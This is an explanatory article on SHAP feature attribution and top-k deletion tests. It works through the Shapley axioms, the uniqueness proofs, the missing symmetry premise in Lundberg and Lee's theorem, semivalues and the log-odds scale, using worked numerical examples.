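# SHAP and top-k deletion tests for feature attribution: what the Shapley axioms guarantee and whether a test score can replace them

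## What do SHAP and top-k deletion tests each do?

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. People use attributions to examine models that are too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that compute these numbers from the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A top-k deletion test grades an attribution by removing the k inputs it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes.

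*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Shapley values as among the most popular approaches to explaining models. Their defenders usually cite a theorem that only the Shapley value divides credit in a way that satisfies a short list of properties, called axioms. Deletion tests have no such theorem, but they measure something on the model being explained. What the two procedures compute determines whether the theorem is a good reason to prefer SHAP and whether a test score could do the same job.

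### The attribution problem

Suppose a model estimates from census data how likely a person is to earn more than $50,000 a year. It gives one woman a 70 percent chance, while its average over everyone in the data is 25 percent. She is married, has a degree and works 50 hours a week. The attribution problem is to divide the 45-point gap among these facts about her.

Attribution would be easy if the model were a weighted sum, because each feature would contribute its weight times the difference between her value and the average value. If each weekly hour adds half a point and the average person works 40 hours, her 50 hours contribute 5 points, regardless of her other features. But most models that need explaining are not weighted sums. A degree may raise the estimate a great deal in one occupation and hardly at all in another, so its effect depends on the other features. Attribution needs a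 theory because of such interactions, which are effects that features have together beyond their separate effects.

Shapley-based methods start from a value function v, where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. This output is the prediction when every feature is present and the starting point, here the 25 percent, when none are. A feature's marginal contribution to a set is the change in v from adding that feature to the set.

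Few models can run with inputs missing, so an absent feature needs a stand-in, called the baseline. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the usual candidates: zeros, the population mean, or values from the training data. With values from the data, one can average over everyone or only over people who share the features that are present. The most common SHAP software averages over everyone, as *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes. The choice of baseline can greatly change a feature's contribution. With a baseline of zero hours instead of the average 40, the woman's working week would contribute 25 points rather than 5. Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution, and everything below takes some value function as given.

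### The Shapley value

For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction in front is a weight, and it looks odd until one thinks of features arriving one at a time. There are n! possible orders of arrival. The members of S can come before i in |S|! arrangements, and the remaining features can come after it in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements. The weight is therefore the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S are already there when i arrives.

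That gives a second way to write the same quantity:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\bigl[v(P_i^r \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^r)\bigr]$$

Here r runs over all orders of the features, and P with its indices is the set of features that precede i in order r. A feature's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all these orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, chose this form because it is convenient for calculation. His players line up in random order, and each player's value is the expected amount they add when they join those ahead of them. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, wrote the same average for the features of a model.

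### An example with three features

A small example will serve from here on. A model has three features, A, B and C. Its output gains 10 only if A and B are both present, and it gains 6 if C is present. With no features the output is 0. The value function is then:

| Features present | Output v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 6 |
| A, B | 10 |
| A, C | 6 |
| B, C | 6 |
| A, B, C | 16 |

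The prediction to explain is 16. The three features can be added in six orders, and we can use the table above to calculate each feature's marginal contribution in each order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5** | **6** |

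The Shapley values are 5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, which add up to 16. C adds 6 in every order, so its value is 6. Whichever of A and B comes first adds nothing, and the other then adds 10. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 10. Shapley describes a market with the same structure, in which a left glove and a right glove are worthless apart but sell for a dollar as a pair. If one person owns the left glove and another owns the right, each has a Shapley value of 50 cents.

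The subset formula gives the same result for A. A contributes 10 when added to the set with only B (weight 1/6) or the set of B and C (weight 1/3), and 0 when added to the empty set (weight 1/3) or the set with only C (weight 1/6). The weighted sum is 10/6 + 10/3 = 5.

A's Shapley value of 5 is an average over orders in which A adds either 0 or 10. It does not predict the effect of removing A, which lowers the output from 16 to 6.

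### A deletion test on the same example

A top-k deletion test scores an existing attribution. The tester sorts the features by their attributions, replaces the top k with a baseline, runs the model again and takes the fall in output as the score. A larger fall counts as a better score, on the assumption that removing the features the model relied on should hurt the prediction most. The aim is to measure faithfulness, which *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, links to the inputs the model relied on most rather than those people find plausible. Variants include removing features one at a time and measuring the area under the resulting curve.

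With k = 1, the test removes C, which has the highest of the Shapley values above. The output falls from 16 to 10, so the score is 6. A ranking with A at the top would have scored 10, because removing A also removes B's contribution. The test therefore scores the Shapley ranking lower than one with A at the top, even though the Shapley values are correct.

### A method and a test of methods

SHAP takes a model and a prediction and produces attributions. A deletion test takes a model, a prediction and a ranking of the features, and scores the ranking. The ranking can come from SHAP, from LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one prediction) or from random shuffling. The test also needs much less from the model. In the example, the Shapley values use all eight entries in the table of v, while the test with k = 1 used only two, 16 and 10. The test score depends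 only on the order of the attributions, not their size, so values of 1, 1 and 100 for A, B and C would have received the same score of 6.

The distinction between an attribution method and a test can blur if someone searches for the k features with the best score and presents them as the explanation. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, several of which look for a small set of features that keeps the model's output high. Such a search returns a list of features but no amount for each one.

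"Preferring SHAP" can mean trusting its axioms over test scores when choosing a method, or reporting the SHAP values instead of a top-k list. A data scientist who finds that LIME does slightly better on a deletion test, but uses SHAP anyway because of its axioms, prefers SHAP in the first sense. *TopoSHAP* (2026), which brings Shapley values to deep learning on topological data, lists four axioms as the reason for its choice of attribution. The example illustrates the second sense. A top-1 list by Shapley value contains only C, whereas the full values of 5, 5 and 6 show that A and B come close behind. An argument for one preference is not automatically an argument for the other, since somebody may choose SHAP for its axioms and publish only the three highest-ranked features, or choose it because it scored well and publish every value.

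### From game theory to SHAP

Shapley's 1953 paper concerned games in which players can form coalitions, and v(S) was the amount that the coalition S could be sure of winning. His 1967 paper applied the Shapley value to economic questions such as how a landlord and the peasants who work the field might divide a crop. The formula doesn't require the players to be people, and statisticians eventually used a model's predictors as the players.

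Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin used Shapley values in 2001 for linear regression with correlated predictors. They trained a separate model on every subset of the features, which is feasible only for a small number of features because 20 features have more than a million subsets. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained individual predictions with Shapley values from 2009 onwards. Their early method also used separate models, but by 2010 they were sampling and filling in the absent features of a single model, so they no longer had to retrain. In 2016 Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick independently proposed a nearly identical sampling scheme as part of a framework called Quantitative Input Influence.

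Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), replacing the label "expectation Shapley values" from their 2016 paper. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and that among such methods, only Shapley values satisfy three desirable properties. Their Kernel SHAP method runs the model on a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. It reached similar accuracy with fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods.

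The same paper, which made the axioms famous in machine learning, supports its case with a removal test as well as the axioms. Lundberg and Lee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and, in images of an 8, masked the 20 percent of pixels that each attribution method marked as best for changing the prediction to a 3. They then compared how far the odds shifted under SHAP, LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT, and read the result as support for using better estimates of SHAP values. The comparison covered 20 images and one pair of digits, which is thin evidence for a general claim.

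### Using both at once: TabSHAP

Researchers still combine the two. In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) fine-tuned a language model to classify table rows written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private", and sought to explain its output. They used an income dataset with 14 features and a heart disease dataset with 13. To remove a feature, they delete its whole entry from the text. Their value function, v, measures how similar the model's class probabilities with only some entries present are to its probabilities with all of them. A feature's score is the average of v over sampled subsets that contain the feature, minus the average over sampled subsets that do not.

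TabSHAP then evaluates these attributions with a deletion test, which deletes up to ten entries in order of rank and tracks the probability of the class the model originally predicted. For comparison, it also deletes entries in random order and in the order SHAP gives for XGBoost, a tree-based model trained on the same kind of data. Confidence fell more steeply with the TabSHAP order. This is decent evidence that the scores track the language model better than chance does, but weaker evidence about how TabSHAP compares with other attribution methods, because the XGBoost ranking explains a different model. On the income data, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.65, and the language model relied more on features such as occupation and education. A LIME ranking computed on the language model itself would have been a harder baseline to beat.

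Chaudhary and colleagues describe TabSHAP's scores as "a tractable proxy" for Shapley values. For each prediction, the method samples at most 800 of the 16,384 subsets possible with 14 features, and it does not apply the Shapley weights. A plain difference between averages with and without a feature is closer to the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value. Covert and colleagues explain that Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the total. TabSHAP then subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to sum to one.

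The example with A, B and C shows the effect of this last step. Over all eight subsets, the average output is 8 with A and 3 without it, so A scores 5, and B scores the same. C scores 8.5 − 2.5 = 6. These scores match the Shapley values, but subtracting the lowest score and rescaling turns them into 0, 0 and 1. (TabSHAP leaves out the empty set, which changes the averages but not the final numbers.) A and B together supply 10 of the 16 and now get no credit. C is still ranked first, so a deletion test with k = 1 gives the same score as it did before the rescaling. A good deletion score for TabSHAP is therefore a reason to trust its ordering of the features but not the amounts, which the Shapley axioms do not guarantee either.

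Other recent work uses deletion scores to choose between methods. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares Kernel SHAP, LIME and leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it alone. The Shapley-based rankings scored clearly better than leave-one-out, while LIME matched them on most scores and did slightly better on one. The step-by-step deletion curves come from a single small model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares versions of SHAP using a deletion score that measures how much more uncertain a model becomes as its top-ranked features are removed. Every exact version satisfies the axioms with respect to its own value function, so the axioms alone are not enough to choose between versions.

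## Which properties single out the Shapley value?

An attribution rule φ takes any value function v on a set N of n features and returns a number φᵢ(v) for each feature i. The Shapley formula is one of infinitely many such rules. Another splits the output equally, and another gives all of it to the first feature listed. The axioms are conditions on the rule, and a proof of about a page shows that only the Shapley formula meets them all. The theorem as stated in the SHAP paper is false because it omits an axiom that the result needs.

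### The four axioms

| Axiom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | (always) | φ₁(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(N) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j | φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Dummy property | v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S | φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Linearity | u = av + bw for two value functions v, w and numbers a, b | φᵢ(u) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w) for every i |

Two features that meet the symmetry condition are interchangeable. In the example with features A, B and C, A and B are interchangeable because each gives 0 alone and 6 together with C.

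Game theorists often assume that v(∅) is zero and leave it out of the efficiency axiom. *Shapley, LIME and SHAP* (Pei, 2018) keeps the term, which suits models better because a model has some output even when no features are known. In the income example, that output is 25 percent.

The Shapley value averages each feature's marginal contribution over all orders of arrival, which makes it easy to check that it satisfies all four axioms. In any single order, each marginal contribution is measured from the output reached by the previous feature, so the contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), and so do their averages. A feature that never changes v contributes zero in every order. Adding or scaling value functions adds or scales the marginal contributions. For symmetry, each order can be paired with the one in which i and j are swapped. If i and j are interchangeable, i contributes as much in the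 first order as j does in the second, so their averages are equal.

### Why no other rule satisfies them

The proof, which follows Shapley's own from 1953, builds every value function out of very simple ones. For a non-empty group T of features, the unanimity game u_T pays 1 if the whole group is present and 0 otherwise:

$$u_T(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \subseteq S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

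The first step is to write v as a constant plus a weighted sum of these games:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} c_T\, u_T(S)$$

To find the weights, start with the smallest groups. A single feature i has the weight v({i}) − v(∅). The weight of a larger group is whatever the smaller groups inside it leave unexplained:

$$c_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subsetneq T} c_R$$

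This always works because only the groups contained in S contribute at S, and c_S is chosen so that their contributions sum to v(S) − v(∅). For a group of two or more features, c_T is the size of their interaction.

In the example, A and B have weight 0 and C has weight 6. The pair A, B produces 10 and its members produce nothing alone, so the pair has weight 10. The pair A, C produces 6, but C already accounts for that, so its weight is 0, and the same goes for B, C. All three features produce 16, which is the 10 and the 6 again, so the full group also has weight 0. The value function is therefore 10 times the AB game plus 6 times the C game:

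| Features present | 10 × AB game | 6 × C game | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, A or B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A, B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C or B, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The second step is to find the attributions for a single game c·u_T, which three of the axioms fully determine. Features outside T never change the output, so the dummy property gives them zero. Any two members of T are interchangeable, because the output is zero if either is missing, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts sum to c, so each member of T gets c/|T|. In the constant part, v(∅), every feature is a dummy and gets zero.

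The third step uses linearity to add up the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must return these numbers. The Shapley value satisfies the axioms, so these numbers are the Shapley values. In the example, the AB game gives 5 each to A and B, and the C game gives 6 to C. These match the averages over the six orders of arrival.

The last formula also shows that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the features that take part. An interaction can be negative, as in a made-up example from *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, in which an analyst estimates the chance that a health-care worker has COVID-19. The estimate is 10 percent with no information, 20 percent given a fever, 96 percent given a positive swab test and 99 percent given both. Fever alone adds 10 points and the swab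 alone adds 86, but together they add only 89. Their interaction is therefore −7 points, and the Shapley value subtracts 3.5 points from each feature's individual effect.

None of the four axioms follows from the other three, because dropping any one of them allows another rule. Without the dummy property, one could divide the output equally among all features, including those the model ignores. Without linearity, one could divide it equally among the features that are not dummies. A, B and C would then get 5⅓ each, although applying the rule to the table's two games separately and adding the results would still give 5, 5 and 6. Without symmetry, one could add the features in one fixed order and credit each with the change it makes. Without efficiency, a family of rules becomes possible. The last two cases have mattered most in the SHAP literature.

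### Young's theorem

In 1985 H. Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and consistency, so consistency can replace both linearity and the dummy property. Consistency requires that if feature i contributes at least as much to every set under value function w as it does under v, then φᵢ(w) is at least φᵢ(v).

Young's argument starts by showing that, under consistency, a feature's attribution can depend only on its own marginal contributions. If a feature has the same marginal contributions under v and w, consistency applies in both directions, so its attribution must be the same under both. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) uses the same observation.

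The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of unanimity games with non-zero weight in v. If there are none, v is constant, so all features are interchangeable and efficiency gives each of them zero. Now suppose the theorem holds for all value functions with fewer such games than v.

If a feature i is missing from at least one of the groups, we can delete every game whose group leaves it out. Those games have the same value whether or not i is present, so deleting them doesn't change i's marginal contributions or its attribution. The remaining sum has fewer games than v, so i's attribution must be its Shapley value. The other features belong to every group. They are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to whatever the rest have not received. The Shapley value gives them the same amounts because it satisfies both axioms.

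In the example, A is not part of the C game, so its attribution is the same as if the AB game were the only one. In the AB game, C is a dummy and gets zero because its marginal contributions are the same as in a constant game, and A and B split the 10. The same reasoning gives C the 6 from its own game. The proof doesn't need linearity because it never adds attributions from different games.

Young stated symmetry in a stronger form, often called anonymity, in which relabeling the features must relabel their attributions in the same way and change nothing else. The proof above needs only the weaker form, that interchangeable features get equal attributions.

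### Lundberg and Lee's theorem and the symmetry dispute

In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee listed efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity (their name for consistency at the time) and credited Young with the uniqueness result. Their 2017 paper has a different list. There Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small linear model,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where M is the number of features and z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They ask for three properties:

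- Local accuracy: g reproduces the model's output for the input that one wants to explain. If φ₀ is the output with no features present, this is the same as efficiency.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from that input gets zero.
- Consistency, as in Young's theorem.

Missingness is easily confused with the dummy property, which concerns features that are present but have no effect. Missingness applies only to missing features, so it imposes no constraint when the input has none.

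According to Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper, only the Shapley values have these three properties. Lundberg and Lee drop symmetry from the list because they call it "redundant in this setting", and they refer to their supplement for the argument.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample to the claim that local accuracy, missingness and consistency single out the Shapley value. Its rule fixes one order of the features and gives each feature its marginal contribution in that order. In the example, the order A, B, C gives 0 to A, 10 to B and 6 to C. These sum to 16, so local accuracy holds. No features are missing, so missingness holds too. B's attribution is its marginal contribution to the set {A}, so a change to the model that lowers none of B's marginal contributions can't lower its attribution. The same is true of A and C, so consistency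 holds. The rule has all three properties but doesn't give the Shapley values of 5, 5 and 6. It fails only symmetry, since A and B are interchangeable but receive 0 and 10.

Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the product of three features that all equal 1. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of the output, while a rule that uses a fixed order gives all of it to the last feature. Van Batenburg constructs a similar rule that removes features in a fixed order. For two features that each produce 1 alone and 3 together, it gives them 2 and 1, although symmetry requires 1.5 each. These counterexamples are enough to disprove uniqueness, because they show that a second rule meets the theorem's conditions.

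There are in fact infinitely many such rules. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* includes a proof that any weighted average over orders has local accuracy and consistency, provided the weights are not negative and sum to one. Each order has both properties by itself, and averaging preserves them. The COVID-19 example suggests why someone might want unequal weights. Clinics rarely take a swab before checking for fever or a cough, so an analyst might count only the orders in which the swab comes last. The third fact in the example is that the worker has no dry cough. The estimate is 5 percent given this fact alone, 15 percent with the fever added, 93 percent with the swab instead and 98 percent given all three facts. In percentage points, rounded to one decimal, the attributions are:

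| Evidence | All six orders equally (SHAP) | Only orders with the swab last |
|---|---|---|
| No dry cough | −3.3 | −5.0 |
| Fever | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Positive swab | 84.2 | 83.0 |

Both columns account for the rise from 10 to 98 percent. The first column gives fever less credit because it includes orders in which the swab has already raised the estimate close to its maximum.

Weighted averages over orders are not the only rules with these properties, a question the same page leaves open. Another rule adds 1 to A's Shapley value and subtracts 1 from B's, whatever the model, which gives 6, 4 and 6 in the example. Local accuracy holds because the total is unchanged, and consistency holds because fixed adjustments cannot make an attribution fall when the model changes. Missingness can be preserved by leaving out the adjustments when a feature is missing. But this rule gives A a credit of 1 even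 in a model that ignores A, which no average over orders would do. Without symmetry, Lundberg and Lee's three properties therefore do not guarantee the dummy property.

### What the argument in the supplement needs

Lundberg and Lee's argument that symmetry is redundant depends on swapping two features, i and j. Van Batenburg and *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* both place the error in equation 9 of the supplement. Van Batenburg finds that the swap gives this equation only if one already assumes symmetry. According to the other paper, the step assumes anonymity, the condition that the features' names make no difference.

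Symmetry follows if the attribution rule does not depend on how features are named. Suppose features i and j are interchangeable in v, and let v* be the value function after swapping their names. Then v* = v because i and j are interchangeable, and φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v*) because the rule does not depend on names. Therefore φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

The supplement's argument is valid, but it depends on the assumption about names (anonymity), which does not follow from consistency. Consistency compares a feature's attribution under one model with the same feature's attribution under another, and never compares i's attribution with j's. Attribution using a fixed order satisfies consistency but still favours some features because of their position in the list. The argument therefore needs anonymity as an extra premise, and anonymity implies symmetry without consistency.

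Adding symmetry to the list makes the theorem true, at least when every feature is present, because it is then Young's theorem in different notation. When a feature is missing, symmetry can conflict with missingness and local accuracy. Van Batenburg gives an example with two features, where the output is 1 with either feature alone and 2 with both, and the input has only the first. Missingness gives the second feature zero. The two are interchangeable, so symmetry gives the first zero as well, but local accuracy requires the attributions to sum to 1. He therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present, and proves that the Shapley value is then the only rule with all four properties.

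He also finds that the formula printed in Theorem 1 breaks local accuracy when a feature is missing. In his example, the attributions sum to 1 instead of 2. The weights in that formula are meant for sets that exclude feature i, but the formula applies them to sets that include it. Lundberg and Lee corrected this in an errata document. The Shapley value formula given earlier does not have this error.

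None of the published reviews of Lundberg and Lee's paper mentions the symmetry error, although one reviewer called a different proof in the supplement "incomplete and hastily written". Others have since restored the symmetry condition without comment. Pei's 2018 account of the theorem includes invariance under permutation, which is anonymity, and Lee's 2022 course slides list symmetry among the fairness axioms.

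The error does not change the numbers that SHAP aims to compute, because the Shapley value weights all orders equally, but it does affect what one can infer about other methods. Lundberg and Lee conclude from Theorem 1 that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Under the corrected theorem, such a method could violate symmetry instead. Their conclusion still holds for methods that are symmetric by design, such as a version of LIME whose weights depend only on how many features are present.

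The correction also means that SHAP's users have to defend equal treatment as an assumption, because the other properties do not imply it. For most models this is easy, because nobody has a reason to favour one column of a dataset over another. It is harder when the features have a natural order. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* contrasts this with the original setting in game theory, where one can subtract the cost of recruiting a player from the team's winnings, so that the order of recruitment no longer matters. The cost of an X-ray cannot be subtracted from a model's prediction in the same way, because the cost is in dollars and the prediction is a probability.

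### Dropping efficiency

Symmetry rules out unequal treatment of the orders. Efficiency has a different job, which is to fix how much weight small and large sets of features receive. Without it, the other three axioms still require a great deal. Linearity makes a feature's attribution a weighted sum of the values v(S). The dummy property forces these values to combine into the feature's marginal contributions, and symmetry makes the weight on each contribution depend only on the size of the set. But the three axioms also allow silly rules, such as doubling every Shapley value or giving every feature zero. To exclude these, game theorists add two conditions. No weight may be negative, and a feature that adds the same amount to every set must get exactly that amount. The rules that remain are called semivalues:

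$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}\,p_s = 1$$

Here p_s is the weight on each set of size s. Every semivalue also satisfies consistency, since no weight is negative.

The Shapley value is one semivalue, and the Banzhaf value, which gives every set the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, is another. Putting all the weight on the empty set gives each feature's effect when it is alone, and putting it all on the largest set gives leave-one-out. The table below compares the four on the running example and on the product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of 0. The product is 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise.

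| Semivalue | p₀, p₁, p₂ | A, B, C in the example | Total | Each feature in the product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 | 5, 5, 6 | 16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5, 5, 6 | 16 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Feature alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 10, 10, 6 | 26 | 1 | 3 |

In the product, a feature changes the output only if the other two are already present. Those two form one of the four sets the feature can join, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. Both arrive before it in one third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The three Banzhaf values leave a quarter of the output unattributed, and this share grows as more features interact. For a product of ten features, each Banzhaf value is 1/512, and together they account for about 2 percent of the output.

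The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree on the running example because its only interaction involves two features. The Shapley value gives each member of a group T a share of c_T/|T|, while the Banzhaf value gives each member c_T/2^(|T|−1). These shares are equal when T has one or two features, and the Banzhaf share is smaller when T has three or more.

Efficiency is enough to determine the Shapley weights. For three features, we can verify this by applying efficiency to the unanimity games. In the game for all three, each feature contributes only when it joins the other two, so p₂ must be 1/3. In the game for a pair, each member contributes only when it joins its partner, with or without the third feature, so p₁ + p₂ must be 1/2 and p₁ is 1/6. In the game for a single feature, that feature always contributes, so p₀ + 2p₁ + p₂ must be 1 and p₀ is 1/3.

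The choice of weights can change the ranking of the features as well as the total. Suppose three features together produce 9, but only if all three are present, and a fourth adds 2.5 regardless of the others. The Shapley value gives 3 to each of the first three and ranks the fourth last. The Banzhaf value gives them 2.25 each and ranks the fourth first. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and that is the case here. Someone who wants the attributions to account for the whole prediction has to use the Shapley value, but if only the ranking matters, there is less reason to insist on efficiency and any semivalue is an option. WeightedSHAP, for example, chooses among the semivalues by fitting the weights to a performance score.

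## What does each property guarantee about an explanation?

The axioms constrain a rule for dividing credit among features, but a SHAP user sees only one list of numbers for one prediction. Each property justifies some conclusions from that list, but people often draw stronger ones.

### Efficiency

Efficiency guarantees that the attributions add up to the difference between the starting output and the prediction. Leave-one-out scores don't always do this. In the running example they add up to 26 instead of 16, because A and B each get full credit for the 10 they produce together. The total can also be too small. If a model outputs 10 when either of two features is present, and both are, removing just one changes nothing, so both get zero.

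Some gradient methods violate efficiency too. Gradient × input multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the model's output at the input. Sarpong and Commey apply it to the function 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output is 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so the only feature gets an attribution of 0.034. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and it attributes the full 0.993 to the feature.

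Efficient attributions are also all in the unit of the model's output, so one can compare how much a difference in dollars and a difference in metres each contribute to a predicted risk, even though the differences themselves aren't comparable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, used this shared unit to group 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study by the attributions behind their predicted cognitive scores. These groups explained more of the variation in the scores than groups formed from an older tree method's attributions. Grouping people by the raw gene-expression data did no better than chance.

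Attributions can add up to the correct total and still divide it wrongly. In the example, attributions of 16, 0 and 0 would also be efficient, although they give A all the credit for an output to which B and C also contribute. A correct total also doesn't show that the software has estimated the values well. Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so its estimates add up no matter how few other subsets it samples.

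### Log-odds and probabilities

Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert them to a probability p. SHAP values that add up in log-odds do not add up in probabilities, because the same step in log-odds moves the probability less near 0 or 100 percent than near 50 percent.

Suppose a model starts at log-odds of 0, which is a probability of 50 percent, and two features each add 2 to the log-odds in either order. Adding one feature raises the probability to 88 percent, and adding the other raises it to 98 percent. Each feature therefore adds 38 percentage points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value in probability is the average, 24 points. Converting each attribution of 2 to probability separately would give 38 points per feature, or 76 in total, although the probability rises by only 48. The features have an interaction of −28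 points in probability even though they have none in log-odds.

Even the sign of an attribution can change between log-odds and probability when the baseline is an average over data. For example, a model with one feature might give half the people in the data log-odds of 0 and the other half log-odds of 4. If a new person gets log-odds of 2, which is the average, the feature's attribution in log-odds is zero. But the average probability is 74 percent and the new person's is 88 percent, so the feature's attribution in probability is 14 percentage points.

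Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive this effect for logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are at their averages and the model predicts a probability above 50 percent, both attributions are zero on the log-odds scale and positive on the probability scale. They also find cases in which the most important feature differs between the two scales. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports real models in which the order of the most important features differs between the scales.

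Rescaling the values afterwards doesn't fix this. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable AI for Trees* that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a non-linear change of output, and they wrote a separate algorithm for that case. Explaining a probability therefore requires computing SHAP values for the probability directly.

### Consistency

Consistency compares the same feature under two models and guarantees that its Shapley value does not fall if its contributions grow. Suppose the joint effect of A and B is 10 in the first model and 14 in the second. Their Shapley values each rise from 5 to 7 while C stays at 6, so A and B overtake C. Consistency does not guarantee that ranking C above A and B was right for the first model.

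The tutorial *Census income classification with XGBoost* in SHAP's own documentation describes consistency as meaning that the values "will order the features correctly". That is too strong, although consistency and symmetry together do give a partial result. The difference between two Shapley values is

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

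If adding i to a set always gives at least as high an output as adding j, every bracket is zero or positive, so i's value is at least as high as j's. Often neither feature dominates in this way. In the original example, the output is 6 with C alone and 0 with A alone, but when B is present, adding A gives 10 and adding C gives 6. C's value is higher by 1 only because the formula weights the two comparisons equally.

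*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the standard example of inconsistency. It compares two small decision trees that score a patient's risk from fever and cough. The first tree gives 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The second adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so it gives 90 for both symptoms and 10 for a cough alone. The four possible combinations of symptoms are equally common among the patients. The first tree splits on fever first, and the second splits on cough first.

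Software for tree models often ranks features by gain, the total reduction in error from a feature's splits. In the first tree, the mean squared error before any split is 1,200. The split on fever lowers it to 800, and the splits on cough then lower it to zero, so fever has a gain of 400 and cough has 800. In the second tree, the error starts at 1,425. The split on cough lowers it to 800, and the splits on fever then lower it to zero, so cough has a gain of 625 and fever has 800. Cough matters more to the second model than to the first, yet its gain is lower.

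| Measure | Fever, tree 1 | Cough, tree 1 | Fever, tree 2 | Cough, tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Saabas, patient with both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Average size of SHAP value, all patients | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

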